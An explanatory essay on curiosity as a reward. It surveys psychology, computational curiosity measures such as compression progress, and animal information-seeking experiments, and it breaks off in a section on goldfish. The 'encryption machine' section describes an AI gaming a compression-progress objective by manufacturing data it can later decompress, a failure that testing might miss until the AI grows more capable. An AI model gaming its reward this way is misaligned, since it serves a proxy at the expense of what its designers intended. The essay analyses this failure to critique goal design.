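# Is new and interesting information the deepest source of reward, for sentient beings and for an advanced AI?

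## The hypothesis and what it would take for it to be true

Curiosity is the motivation to obtain information. People follow news from places they will never visit, and many other animals inspect objects they can neither eat nor mate with. Psychologists have often treated curiosity as one motive among several, alongside hunger, thirst, sex and the care of young. The hypothesis is that new and interesting information is the deepest reward a sentient being (one that can feel) gets, deeper than the pleasures of food, sex or comfort. It also holds that an advanced AI would share this reward, and would preserve a world full of living creatures instead of consuming it, because such a world offers more to be curious about than a barren one.

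At least four claims sit inside those sentences, and each needs its own evidence:

1. New information is rewarding in itself, and not only as a means to something else.
2. It is the most basic reward that sentient beings have.
3. An advanced AI would have this reward too.
4. An agent driven by it would not destroy other beings or seize what they need.

### From Aristotle to GitHub

Aristotle's *Metaphysics* opens with "all men by nature desire to know", and *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) starts a defence of curiosity from the same line. The line supports only the weakest of the four claims, that people want information for its own sake, because it does not compare the desire to know with any other desire.

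Psychology long had trouble making room for even that much. Berridge (2018) recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that the concepts of drive and drive reduction dominated thinking about reward from about 1900 to the 1970s. A drive was an unpleasant state, such as hunger or thirst, that pushed an animal to act, and reward was whatever reduced the drive. On this theory, food rewards a hungry rat because it ends the hunger, and a rat that is well fed and safe has nothing left to work for.

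In the 1950s and 1960s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne studied curiosity, which he called "rather embarrassing" for the older theories (quoted in Nagel). *Curiosidad y exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970), the Spanish version of a 1966 article in *Science*, gives several examples. Hungry rats may inspect something new before they eat. Monkeys shut in a box will work for up to 19 hours at a stretch to open a door and see into the next room, and rats will press a bar just for a brief light or a buzz. Exploration also appears so soon after birth that young animals have hardly had time to learn that it leads to food.

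Berlyne's conclusion from these animals was more modest than the claim that curiosity lies deeper than hunger. He argued that the brain has to choose among competing responses, that it often lacks the information to do so, and that this lack is uncomfortable. Curiosity is that discomfort, and information is rewarding because it relieves it. This account keeps the older idea that reward comes from relieving a drive, but it traces the drive to conflicts inside the nervous system instead of disturbances in the body's tissues. Some of Berlyne's preliminary results fit the idea. Subjects could press a key to replace a blurred picture, and a sharp version of the same picture worked better as a reward than a sharp picture of something else. The sharp version seemed to work best when the blur was moderate, so that subjects could form competing guesses but couldn't tell which was right.

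Drive theory also failed to explain hunger. Berridge describes rats that could press a bar to deliver food straight into their stomachs. In some studies they did not press it, and in others they earned only about 30 per cent of their normal calories. Dogs that received a full day's nutrients by vein kept eating their usual meals and grew obese. In Berridge's account, hunger works mainly by making food more attractive. Berlyne's cases are therefore good evidence that curiosity does not depend on bodily need. They are not evidence that curiosity is more fundamental than bodily need, because the theory they contradict was wrong about bodily need too.

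People have recently extended the hypothesis to AI. *AI Futures*, an essay on GitHub, treats curiosity as the "primary drive" of independent intelligent beings. It derives from this an "Interesting World Hypothesis", which holds that such AIs would have a selfish reason not to harm humans. Elon Musk and contributors to online forums have proposed versions of the same idea.

### Finishing a detective story

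Suppose a reader stays up late to finish a detective novel. Learning the murderer's name has no instrumental value for the reader, meaning that it doesn't help the reader get anything else. If it still makes the reader more likely to buy the next book in the series, it has worked as a reward, which in the technical sense is any signal that makes a system more likely to repeat what led to it. The reward is intrinsic because it comes from the learning that happens inside the reader, not from food, money or a score.

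That definition doesn't mention feeling. In the lecture handout *Knowledge and surprise*, Nagel (2023) compares a learning machine's reward to points in a game. People can also act on a reward they don't feel. Berridge cites cocaine users who kept choosing the drug over salt water at a dose too low to produce any sensation. Pleasure is the part of reward that is felt. *Can they Feel?*, an article on patients who cannot communicate, describes pleasure as the feature that makes experiences good and attractive. Our reader may feel a lot of pleasure or none when the detective unmasks the murderer.

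The urge to keep reading a mystery past midnight is wanting, and the enjoyment of its solution is liking. They usually occur together, but anyone who has raced through a bad thriller and felt cheated at the end has wanted without liking. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes a much more drastic separation in rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the chemical messenger dopamine in two regions deep in the brain. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but when a sweet liquid ran into their mouths, their faces showed the usual signs of liking it.

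An animal that works for information shows that it wants the information, but a hypothesis about the deepest *pleasure* also needs evidence that the animal likes it. Berlyne found a related gap between interest and pleasure using simple visual patterns. The patterns that drew people's curiosity tended to get higher ratings for being "interesting", while those that people chose to see again once they knew them well tended to get higher ratings for being "pleasing".

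### Why one claim does not bring the next

Even the claim that information is rewarding in itself is hard to test. *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) considers a monkey that performs a task for the chance to look around. The monkey may enjoy the view, or it may assume that the view will reveal something useful, and an observer cannot easily tell which. The best check is to offer information the animal cannot use, give it time to learn this, and see whether it keeps working for the information. If its interest fades, the information had only instrumental value. The origin of curiosity does not settle the question, because natural selection may well have favoured curious animals for the food they found, and those animals may still want information for its own sake.

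Passing that test would show that information, like sweetness and warmth, is rewarding without serving a further goal, but not that it is a deeper source of reward than they are.

Even if new and interesting information is the deepest source of reward in every animal, it might not be in an AI, because an animal's rewards come from its evolutionary history, while an AI's come from its design and training. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing, was rewarded only for winning, and Nagel uses it as an example of a completely incurious agent that gains knowledge. The forum post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that a system can investigate things simply because doing so is useful. One reader replied that capabilities like curiosity would emerge in training wherever they helped to increase reward. That may be right, but the curious behaviour would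 then serve some other reward. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the broader objection that an emotion can be useful, even critical, in a human brain and still be unlikely to appear in an AI.

*AI Futures* reaches its conclusion by a different argument, which doesn't rank human pleasures. It argues that an independent AI must be curious to become intelligent and stay so. If that were true, an AI would be curious even if people turned out to value food more than new information. AlphaZero counts against a general rule of this kind, though not decisively, because a chess player can see the whole board and a game averages about 40 moves a side. Nagel thinks animals need curiosity because so much of the natural world is out of sight and rewards in it are rare.

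A thoroughly curious AI could still be dangerous. Children take insects apart out of interest. An agent that finds people interesting has a reason to keep some of them alive for as long as they have something to teach it, but it could do that in a zoo. *AI Futures* argues that such an agent also has reason to leave people their land, energy and freedom, because humans with more autonomy make for a more stimulating environment. This is an additional premise about what interests an AI and does not follow from curiosity alone.

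### Four meanings of "most basic"

"Most basic" could mean earliest in evolution. Information-seeking is old. Kidd and Hayden point to *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 nerve cells, which searches close by for about 15 minutes in a new patch and then abruptly heads off in a new direction. Its path gives up some immediate food for knowledge of where food is, and a network of three neurons could plausibly do the calculation. But the knowledge is about food, so the worm is better evidence that animals have long used information to get other rewards than that they have long found information rewarding in itself. The evolutionary claim would be weakened if animals from the oldest branches of the family tree found feeding rewarding but not information they cannot use.

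The hypothesis could also mean that all other rewards work through information, so that sugar or a caress pleases only because the recipient learns something from it. This is the most ambitious reading. It predicts that a spoonful of sugar would not reward a hungry animal that fully expected it and learned nothing from it. A single reward that still worked when there was nothing left to learn would refute this reading.

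A third reading is that the desire for information is the strongest motive and prevails when motives conflict. Warden (1931), in *Animal Motivation*, set out a way to measure the strength of motives in rats. The experimenter places a standard obstacle between the animal and a goal, varies the goal, and compares how strongly each one motivates the animal to cross. Warden's group studied hunger, thirst, sex, maternal care and exploration this way. Warden distrusted the simpler method of offering two goals at once, because the two internal states interfere with each other and nobody can say how much starvation should balance how much sexual deprivation. Any claim that one motive is strongest faces a similar difficulty, because a motive's strength depends on the level of need, such as how long the animal has gone without food.

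Berlyne's own results count against any blanket version of this reading, because the preference for novelty seems to depend on being calm. Hunger, pain, fear and noise make people less inclined to seek out what is new or complex. In one experiment, rats that had received only salt water pressed a bar about 12 times in 15 minutes for an unfamiliar stimulus and 5 times for a familiar one. Rats on the stimulant methamphetamine preferred the familiar stimulus, pressing about 9 times for it and 4 times for the unfamiliar one.

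Finally, "most basic" could describe what people value most when they think it over. Evidence against the hypothesis would then be that people who have known both absorbing interest and other goods, such as love or company, would on reflection rather give up the interest. What people do when their motives conflict is a poor guide to this. Robinson and Berridge describe addicts who have intense urges to take a drug they no longer expect to like much, and who often sincerely wish to quit, so people can act on a motive they don't endorse. Conversely, a person might set curiosity aside when hungry and still choose to build a life around it.

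The readings differ in how much they would support the claim about AI. If a common mechanism underlies all reward, it might well extend to any system that learns. There is much less reason to expect a machine with a different origin to share a reward that is only old, strong in mammals, or valued by thoughtful people.

### Novelty, information or knowledge

All of this assumes that curiosity has a single target, and researchers do not agree on what it is. Nagel's survey of the field finds that some researchers name knowledge, others name information, and several use both words without explaining how they relate. Berlyne described two kinds of curiosity. Perceptual curiosity, found in animals and people, seeks informative stimulation, and epistemic curiosity, found in people, seeks knowledge. Novelty is another candidate. Rats in a maze tend to choose the arm they have not just visited, and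 Nagel reports that they do so because the place is relatively new, not because turning left after turning right is a change.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts that most animals could want knowledge as such, because they have no concept of it. On his view, a lost bee wants an answer to the question of where the hive is, and does not think about its own state of mind. In places he says that curiosity aims at a belief that answers the question. Nagel objects that a false belief can also answer the question. If a friend maliciously gives the reader of the detective story the wrong name, the reader's curiosity may well stop without having achieved its aim. Nagel proposes instead that curiosity works as an appetite for surprise. Even an animal with no concept of knowledge can be surprised, and since creatures like us learn when events violate our expectations, the appetite for surprise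 amounts to a desire to gain knowledge.

That last step depends on surprise and learning occurring together, as they mostly do for an animal in a natural environment. They might not for an agent that can choose or make its own inputs, and what the agent seeks then makes a large practical difference. An agent that wanted only answers could be content with false ones, and one that wanted only novelty might be content with television static, which never repeats itself and teaches nothing. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) therefore ties curiosity to regularities that the observer can still learn.

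## How a system can score information as interesting, and how the scores fail

A program needs a way to measure how interesting information is before it can seek out the interesting kind. The usual approach borrows from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that bring it the most reward over time. A curious program calculates this reward itself by comparing what it has just observed with what it had observed or expected before. Five scores recur in the research: visit counts, prediction error, information gain, learning progress and compression progress. The choice of score affects what the program explores and when it stops.

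### Counting visits

The simplest score measures novelty. The agent counts how often it has been in each situation and gives itself more reward for the rare ones. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, use this formula:

novelty = −log₂ [ (C + 1/N) / (T + 1) ]

Here C is the number of times the agent has met the situation, T is the total number of observations it has made, and N is the number of situations that exist. The 1/N term gives a situation the agent has never met a probability above zero. Suppose an agent has made 999 observations in a world of 100 rooms. A room it has entered 99 times scores 3.3 bits, and a room it has never entered scores 16.6 bits. The agent therefore heads for the new room, and in the long run it divides its time about equally among all the rooms.

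Counting visits works as long as the rooms are few and easy to tell apart. A camera on a moving robot almost never records exactly the same image twice, so by a strict count everything it sees is new. The designer has to decide which images count as the same, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that the score then depends completely on that decision. Even in a small world, the agent keeps touring the rooms long after it has learned everything about them.

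### Surprise and the noisy television

Prediction error rewards the agent for being wrong. If the agent's model gave probability p to what happened, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. An event given probability 1 scores 0 bits, a fair coin toss scores 1 bit, and a one-in-a-thousand event scores about 10 bits.

*Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes a system of this kind from 1990. One neural network predicted what the agent would sense next. Another chose the agent's actions, and part of its reward was proportional to the first network's errors. This reward was based on the assumption that there is something to learn wherever predictions are wrong.

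Prediction errors often shrink as an agent learns, but a television showing static produces errors that never shrink. An agent that seeks prediction error will keep watching the static indefinitely, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. The problem arises because prediction error mixes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance and can be reduced with more data, with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and can't.

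Schmidhuber notes that the same thing happens without randomness, when a process is lawful but too complicated for the agent's predictor. An agent with a weak enough model could get stuck on something that an agent with a better model would learn to predict and then leave.

One later remedy uses a group of models instead of one, and the agent seeks observations on which their predictions disagree. Once the models have all been trained on plenty of static, they predict the same wide range of outcomes for it, so the agent stops seeking it even though no model can predict what will appear. The other remedies reward the agent for what it learns from its errors.

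### Two coins

Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. For each hypothesis, the agent compares the probability it gave the hypothesis before the observation with the probability it gives it afterwards:

information gain = sum over all hypotheses of P(after) × log₂ [ P(after) / P(before) ]

Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. The chance of heads on the first toss is three in four. If the coin lands heads, the observer's probability that it has two heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the gain is 2/3 × log₂(4/3) + 1/3 × log₂(2/3), or about 0.08 bits. If it lands tails, the observer knows the coin is fair, and the gain is 1 bit. The average gain from the toss, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.31 bits.

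The surprise is larger in both cases, at 0.42 bits for heads and 2 bits for tails. After the first tail, the observer knows that the coin is fair, so further tosses give no more information about it, but each still produces one bit of surprise. An agent seeking surprise would therefore keep tossing, while one seeking information about the coin would stop. The idealised knowledge-seeking agent of AI theory is immune to noise for the same reason.

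If the coin keeps landing heads, the gain falls toward zero more slowly. After ten heads in a row, the observer can expect to gain about 0.005 bits from the next toss. The total gain cannot average more than 1 bit, however many tosses there are, because the observer started with only 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it was.

Information gain has weaknesses too. An agent can only gain information about hypotheses it is able to consider. Schmidhuber's example is pi, whose digits look random to any simple statistical method, although a very short program can compute all of them. An agent that considered only how often each digit appears would soon conclude that there was nothing more to find. A second weakness is that the computation needed to find the most informative series of actions grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead, so practical systems have to approximate.

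### Six rewards in a maze

Gruaz and colleagues compared these scores by simulating agents in small artificial worlds. Most had 100 locations, arranged as grid-like rooms joined by corridors. Some worlds contained a "sink", a room that was easy to enter and hard to leave because many one-way passages led into it. Others contained a "source", a room with many one-way passages leading out, or a random room, where an action might take the agent to any neighbouring location.

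Each agent pursued one of six rewards. The first three were novelty, surprise and information gain. The fourth was a form of empowerment, which is high where an agent has many actions with distinct and predictable results. The fifth combined surprise with a preference for varied behaviour, and the sixth was higher for rarely visited places and for the bottlenecks that lead to isolated places. The researchers measured how quickly each agent found every location, how accurately it learned the layout, and how evenly it spread its visits.

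On average across 135 types of world, information gain was the best single reward for finding locations and learning the layout, and novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. But the results varied considerably between worlds. Novelty was among the best rewards for finding locations and learning the layout in a world laid out as a single line, but among the worst in a heavily branched world, because the agents sometimes preferred a familiar route to a rarely visited place over an action they had never tried, and so missed whole branches.

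The agents that sought surprise explored well at first. Once they knew their surroundings, they spent a large share of their time in the random room, a small-scale example of the noisy-TV problem. The agents that sought information gain did not get stuck there, but their reward fell to nothing as they learned, and they drifted towards acting at random. The agents that sought empowerment barely explored. They scored unknown places as ones where their actions would make no difference, so they stayed where they were, usually in the sink.

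A simple mixture that added information gain and novelty together did best. When information gain made up half or three quarters of the total, the agents almost always did about as well as the best single-reward agents on all three measures. With the three-quarters mixture, they were also close to the best at finding an external reward, whether it was there from the start or appeared later, with or without an announcement. The combination makes sense because information gain gives an agent a reason to try every action, and novelty gives it a reason to keep checking places it already understands, which helps if the world can change.

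These were easy conditions. The agents had perfect memories and an exact list of locations, so they never had to work out which situations count as the same. The researchers also tuned how decisively each agent acted, separately for each combination of reward, measure and type of world. The six rewards did not include learning progress or compression progress.

Agents that sought surprise behaved very differently from agents that sought information gain. But when an agent wandered at random through an unfamiliar world, its surprise and its information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87. A brain signal that tracks surprise could therefore easily be mistaken for one that tracks information gain, unless the experiment includes events that are surprising but teach nothing.

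### Paying for improvement

Learning progress is the fall in the agent's prediction error:

learning progress = error of the old model − error of the new model

Static and a blank wall both earn nothing under a score for learning progress, because the prediction error stays high for static and is already low for the wall. Schmidhuber imagines a room where every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains noise. An agent that seeks learning progress only has to learn to keep opening new red boxes.

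Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, propose that curiosity and learning reinforce each other. They describe robots that learned skills in a sensible order by focusing on whatever they were improving at. Psychologists have since tested the idea on people.

It is hard to decide which errors to count when measuring learning progress. An agent that checks its model only on recent observations may not notice that it is getting worse at things it learned earlier. Checking the model on everything the agent has observed solves this, but takes longer as the record grows. Learning progress also doesn't include the size of the model, so an agent can reduce its errors on past observations to zero by memorising them without understanding anything.

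Compression progress deals with memorising by charging for the model as well. Let C be the number of bits needed to write down the model, plus the bits needed to record everything the model fails to predict. Then:

compression progress = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

Both models have to account for the same history, including the latest observation. Memorising no longer helps, because the model grows by one bit for every bit the agent saves on its errors.

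Three streams of 1,000 binary digits show how this score differs from prediction error. The first is all ones. The second records the flips of a fair coin. The third starts with ten arbitrary digits, not all zero, and then follows a rule: each new digit is 1 if the digits seven and ten places back differ, and 0 if they match. The third stream looks like coin flips. About half its digits are ones, and it repeats only after 1,023 digits.

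An observer who notices when one digit is more common than the other, but doesn't yet know the rule, needs about 10 bits to record the constant stream and about 1,000 bits for each of the others. If the observer then finds the rule, and the rule takes 50 bits to write down, the stream that obeys it shrinks to 60 bits, with 50 for the rule and 10 for the ten starting digits.

| Stream | Surprise per digit before the rule is found | Surprise per digit afterwards | Compression progress from finding the rule |
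|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits | 0 bits |
| Coin flips | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Short rule | 1 bit | 0 bits | 940 bits |

Prediction error scores the coin flips the same as the rule-generated digits at first, and far higher once the observer has learned the rule. Visit counts also fail to separate the two streams. If the observer counts runs of thirty digits, almost every run in both is new. Only compression progress picks out the stream with something to discover, and only when the observer discovers the rule. After that, the old and new models are the same, so the stream scores as low as the row of ones.

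The result also depends on the observer. Someone who looks back at only the last nine digits can predict the next one hardly better than by guessing and will never find the rule, so the stream is effectively noise to them.

Oddly, compression progress can reward a slower observer more for finding the same rule. Suppose a quicker observer finds the rule after only 100 digits. The record shrinks from 100 bits to 60, so the reward is 40 bits. The slower observer, who took 1,000 digits, gets 940 bits. The reward depends on how much unexplained data has accumulated before the insight, so an agent might get a larger reward by letting more accumulate first.

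### Schmidhuber's scientists, composers and comedians

Schmidhuber has built a general theory of curiosity on this score. The agent's two main parts are a model that learns to predict or compress everything the agent has observed, and a separate controller that chooses the agent's actions. The controller's internal reward is the model's improvement, not its accuracy or its error, so the controller has to find experiences from which the model can still learn.

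Schmidhuber's theory also avoids an objection to a rival theory. Karl Friston and colleagues describe agents that act to make their sensations predictable, and critics reply that such an agent should shut itself in a dark, silent room. Schmidhuber's agent would leave the room once it had got used to the dark, because it would have nothing more to learn there.

The theory separates beauty from interest. To a given observer, a thing is beautiful if the observer can describe it in few bits, and it is interesting while the number of bits is falling. In symbols, interest is the rate at which beauty changes over time:

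I = dB/dt

Schmidhuber believes this explains much of what people do for its own sake. A physicist looks for short laws that summarise many observations. Newton's law of gravity compressed the records of falling apples and other objects, and Einstein's theory of relativity compressed some of the deviations from Newton's law. A listener enjoys a melody that is familiar enough to follow but contains a harmony they haven't yet learned to expect. After twenty hearings in a row, the listener has nothing left to learn and the melody becomes boring.

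Schmidhuber explains humour with a joke about the "Four Big F's" that drive living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The last word breaks the pattern, so the reader at first needs extra bits to encode it. Once the reader sees how it fits after all, it needs fewer bits, and Schmidhuber identifies that reduction with the fun.

The theory explains well why interest fades, why experts and beginners are bored by different things, and why pure noise and pure repetition are both dull. But these explanations are qualitative. Schmidhuber does not count the bits that a listener saves on a melody or a reader saves on a joke, so it is hard to say what reaction to a joke would prove the theory wrong.

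Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, accepts the principle but thinks it leaves out two things about people. First, they care far more about some kinds of data than others, such as faces and the relationships of people they know, so compressing this data by one bit is worth more to them than saving a bit elsewhere. Second, they discount delayed rewards steeply. Schmidhuber says that someone looking at a complex painting should view its parts in whatever order brings the most learnable novelty. Looks replies that people will take the quick insights first and spoil the rest. On this view, the most satisfying works of art control the pace at which people experience them.

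Schmidhuber's claim is narrower than the hypothesis that information is the deepest reward. He excludes the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day and the beauty of a song that reminds someone of a first kiss, because these come from other rewards. He writes that artists and physicists follow the drive for compression progress when they are not busy with external rewards. He also points out that the reward for learning eventually vanishes in a world with nothing left to learn, while an agent there may still need its daily food.

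### Guessing where the next discovery is

A practical defect of information gain, learning progress and compression progress is that the agent finds out how interesting something was only after learning from it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that this is too late for a system that has to choose its own problems, since it can't study everything to find out what is interesting. They redefine interest as the compression progress that an agent can *expect* from further effort. This is closer to how people ordinarily use the word, since they call a thing interesting because they suspect there is more to find out about it.

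They ask whether past discoveries predict future ones. They track the length of the shortest known description of a string of digits as the search for a shorter one continues. The length stays level for a while, drops when the search finds a hidden regularity, and levels off again. They prove that the best guide to further drops is how recent the last one was. They measure the time since that drop in bits of additional model complexity searched without success, and each extra bit roughly halves the chance of another drop. The size and number of earlier discoveries hardly matter. Many practical systems instead use the size of the latest improvement as their guide.

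How optimistic the agent should be about further progress depends on the kind of world it lives in. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare a world whose strings come from random typing with one whose strings come from random computer programs. The second world contains more hidden order. If the gap between the current description and the point the search has reached is 100 bits, their formula gives about 2,500 times as much expected future progress in the second world as in the first. In a third world, which favours strings that are quick to compute, they expect almost no further progress, because the search would already have found a good description.

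Experiments with three simple computing systems showed the same trends. But the theory relies on running times so long that most could never occur in a physical computer. Its modest, sensible practical advice is to stay with whatever has most recently yielded an insight, other things being equal.

Another approach, used by the OMNI framework, is to ask a language model what is interesting, on the grounds that a model trained on human writing has learned human judgements about what is new and worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber agree that this works in practice, but object that a machine need not learn most from the same things as a person, because the two start with different knowledge and learn in different ways. The same reasoning weakens any simple inference from human curiosity to an AI's, since two agents could share a drive for compression progress and still find quite different things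 interesting.

### The encryption machine

In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI, and expected it to lead to science and art. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* recounts Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection during the questions afterwards. An AI with this goal could make more compression progress by building a machine that encrypts a monotonous stream of ones and zeros with a random secret key and later reveals the key.

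Suppose the machine encrypts a million ones with a 128-bit key. The AI cannot break the code, so it has to store a million digits that look like noise. Once it receives the key, it can replace those digits with the key, the decryption program and a note that the message was all ones, which together might take 10,000 bits. This saves 990,000 bits, about a thousand times as much as the observer of the three streams saved by finding the rule. The machine then repeats the process with a new key.

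The machine exploits the oddity about slow learners by deliberately accumulating unexplained material and supplying the insight once there is a lot of it. An agent that valued only compression progress might get more reward from this machine than from a rainforest.

Arbital uses the case to illustrate a general mistake, in which someone proposes a goal for an AI, thinks of attractive ways to pursue it, and overlooks an unattractive way that scores higher. Testing may not reveal the problem, because an AI that cannot yet build the machine could behave like a scientist or an artist throughout its development, then change when it became more capable.

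Looks examined a very similar case, suggested by Steve Rayhawk, in which the agent sees a long sequence from a random-number generator and then looks up the short "seed" that produced it. Whether the agent gains anything depends on how it counts running time. If only the length of a program matters, it gains nothing. The agent could have written a short program that tries every possible seed until one fits, so it had a compact description before it saw the seed. If running time also counts slightly, the gain is small.

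The same goes for encryption. The key must be much shorter than the message for revealing it to help an agent compress the message, so an agent with unlimited time could find the key by trying every possibility. But every real agent has limited time, so the machine can reward it, and Schmidhuber designed compression progress for such agents. Looks therefore suggests giving sequences like these zero weight and giving more to data such as books or faces, but concedes that this makes the principle less elegant.

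Do the other scores escape?

A score based on visit counts keeps rewarding the agent for reading the machine's encrypted messages if it counts raw sequences of digits, because each message is new. If the designer treats all encrypted messages as the same situation, the reward soon fades. Prediction error fails more simply, because it rewards the agent for the million unpredictable digits themselves, even if the machine never reveals the key. Static on an ordinary television would have the same effect.

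Information gain can avoid this problem if the agent is curious only about things that stay the same. Its total gain from learning how the machine works cannot average more than its initial uncertainty about it, just as the observer of the two coins could expect at most 1 bit. If the agent also wants to know each new key, it can gain 128 bits from every message indefinitely. In the same way, an agent that wanted to know how a fair coin landed could gain a bit from every toss.

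A reward for learning progress can also avoid this failure, depending on how progress is measured. The key to one message does not help the agent predict the next, so an agent that measures its progress only on new messages gets no reward from learning the key. Suppose the machine reveals each key halfway through the message. The agent's prediction error then falls at the halfway point, rises when a new message begins, and falls again at the next key. An agent that rewards itself for every fall and ignores the rises will collect reward indefinitely. If it also subtracts the rises, the gains and losses cancel.

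A similar penalty would make compression progress useless. The agent would lose one bit of reward for every bit that new observations added to its compressed record. This would cancel about all the reward from the encryption machine, but it would do the same to most new experiences, so the agent's safest course would be to stay in the dark room.

A better repair would be to test the old and new models on sealed records that the agent had not chosen and could not influence. Knowing the key to its own machine would not help the agent there, but knowing a law of physics might. However, someone would have to choose what the records contained, and that choice would determine much of what the agent found interesting.

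## What animals and people give up for information they cannot use

Researchers can't look up how much reward a pigeon gets from a piece of information, as a programmer can for an artificial agent, so they measure what the pigeon will give up for it. The information has to be useless, so that instrumental value can't explain what the pigeon gives up.

*To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual experiment. An animal chooses between two options, each of which leads to a short wait and then to either food or nothing. In the informative option, a signal at the start of the wait reveals the outcome. For example, one colour always precedes food and another never does. The other option also gives signals, but they are unrelated to the outcome. The animal sees the signal only after it has chosen, so the information can't get it any more food. If it still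 prefers the informative option, the experimenter can reduce the food in that option to see how much the animal will give up before it switches.

*Comparative curiosity*, a study of great apes and children, describes a stricter standard that some researchers use. The animal must give up a reward for the information, gain no advantage from it, and give up more when there is more information to gain. An ape that tastes an unfamiliar food does not meet this standard, because it learns whether the food is worth eating again.

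### A quarter of the water

In 2015 Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin published an experiment in which rhesus macaques gambled for water, with columns on a screen showing how much they could win. According to the University of Rochester, the monkeys consistently chose the gamble that revealed the result at once, even when it offered up to 25 per cent less water. They were also more curious when the stakes were higher. Scientific American's *How the Science of Curiosity Boosts Learning* reports that they chose to learn the result early 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

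Mice, rats, pigeons and starlings prefer the informative option too. Pigeons, which Jessica Stagner, Thomas Zentall and others have studied, choose it even when it yields a fifth as much food. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) cites a more extreme result. Starlings preferred an option that gave food on 5 per cent of trials to one that gave food on 50 per cent, when the only other difference was that the first option gave an early signal of the outcome during a ten-second wait. Over 100 choices, a bird that always took the informative option would give up 45 meals out of 50.

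This doesn't show that starlings are more curious than monkeys, partly because the starlings gave up their 45 meals for very little information. Early news about an even chance provides 1 bit, but news about a one-in-twenty chance provides only 0.29 bits on average. The birds also avoided ten seconds of not knowing.

Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues, who studied the starlings, proposed that the birds were following a good rule for finding food. In the wild, a bird that learns it won't catch something can look elsewhere, so it loses little time after bad news. A starling following this rule would ignore the wait after bad news when it compares the two options. In 100 informative trials, it would count a total of 50 seconds of waiting after 5 good signals, for 5 meals, or one meal every 10 seconds. In 100 uninformative trials, it would count 1,000 seconds for 50 meals, or one every 20 seconds.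 The informative option would therefore look twice as good, even though it provides a tenth as much food. The rule fails in the laboratory because the bird has to sit through the wait after bad news. On this account, the starling's apparent taste for information is a side effect of how it seeks food.

The original version of this model could not explain why rats, unlike pigeons and starlings, abandon the informative option when choosing it means giving up a lot of reward. Animals may instead prefer early news because it lets them prepare for the reward, for example by salivating or moving to the right place. That could explain a mild preference, but Ajuwon and colleagues doubt in their review that preparation is worth the large losses some animals accept.

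### Does a pigeon want bad news?

Another explanation is that the animal wants good news. A light that always precedes food becomes attractive in its own right, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. If the food light attracts the animal more than the light that signals no food repels it, the animal will choose the informative option even if it does not value information.

This account instead predicts that an animal that wants information will want both the good signal and the bad signal, since each provides exactly 1 bit when food and no food are equally likely. Pigeons don't appear to want both, because they show little interest in an option that clearly signals only bad outcomes. Rats are harder to classify. They prefer the informative option even when no conspicuous signal announces the food, which suggests that they value knowing. But *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural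 meta-malleability* points out that rats pursued good news more readily than equally informative bad news.

Monkeys may also have both motives. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, two monkeys first saw a cue that signalled a 0, 50 or 100 per cent chance of reward. They could then search three blank shapes with their eyes for a hidden cue that showed whether the reward would come. Looking did not affect whether or when it arrived. The monkeys' searching reflected both a tendency to reduce uncertainty and the attraction of cues they had learned to associate with reward.

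Some experiments leave out food, so the animals cannot be working for good news about it. In 1953 the psychologist Robert Butler showed that monkeys in a box would learn to tell two coloured cards apart to get a look outside. Nagel describes Harry Harlow's monkeys, which worked on a mechanical puzzle with six catches, clasps and levers until they could open it accurately in the right order. Their progress resembled that of hungry or thirsty animals in other learning experiments. But the monkeys in both experiments may have been working for the pleasure of the view or of handling things, rather than for information.

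In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game of hide-and-seek with no reward. Pressing either of two buttons made a puppet appear, but its position was less predictable with one button than with the other. When the monkeys could perceive the difference, their choices shifted towards the button with moderate uncertainty, whether the alternative had less or more. Both buttons produced a puppet, so the pleasure of seeing one can't explain the shift. This is good evidence that uncertainty itself can attract monkeys, although they didn't have to give up food or water for it.

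### Goldfish and octopuses

There is little evidence from animals other than mammals and birds, and researchers have tested only one fish species in this way, the goldfish. Eight goldfish each made more than 500 choices over 30 days between an informative and an uninformative option. Both options gave food half the time after a five-second wait, so the fish gave up no food by choosing the informative one. They developed no preference for it.

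The fish had learned what the signals meant. They stayed near the feeder after the signal for food and swam away after the signal for no food. When Ajuwon and colleagues later let them choose between signals directly, the fish picked the no-food signal over one that meant an even chance of food only 17 per cent of the time.

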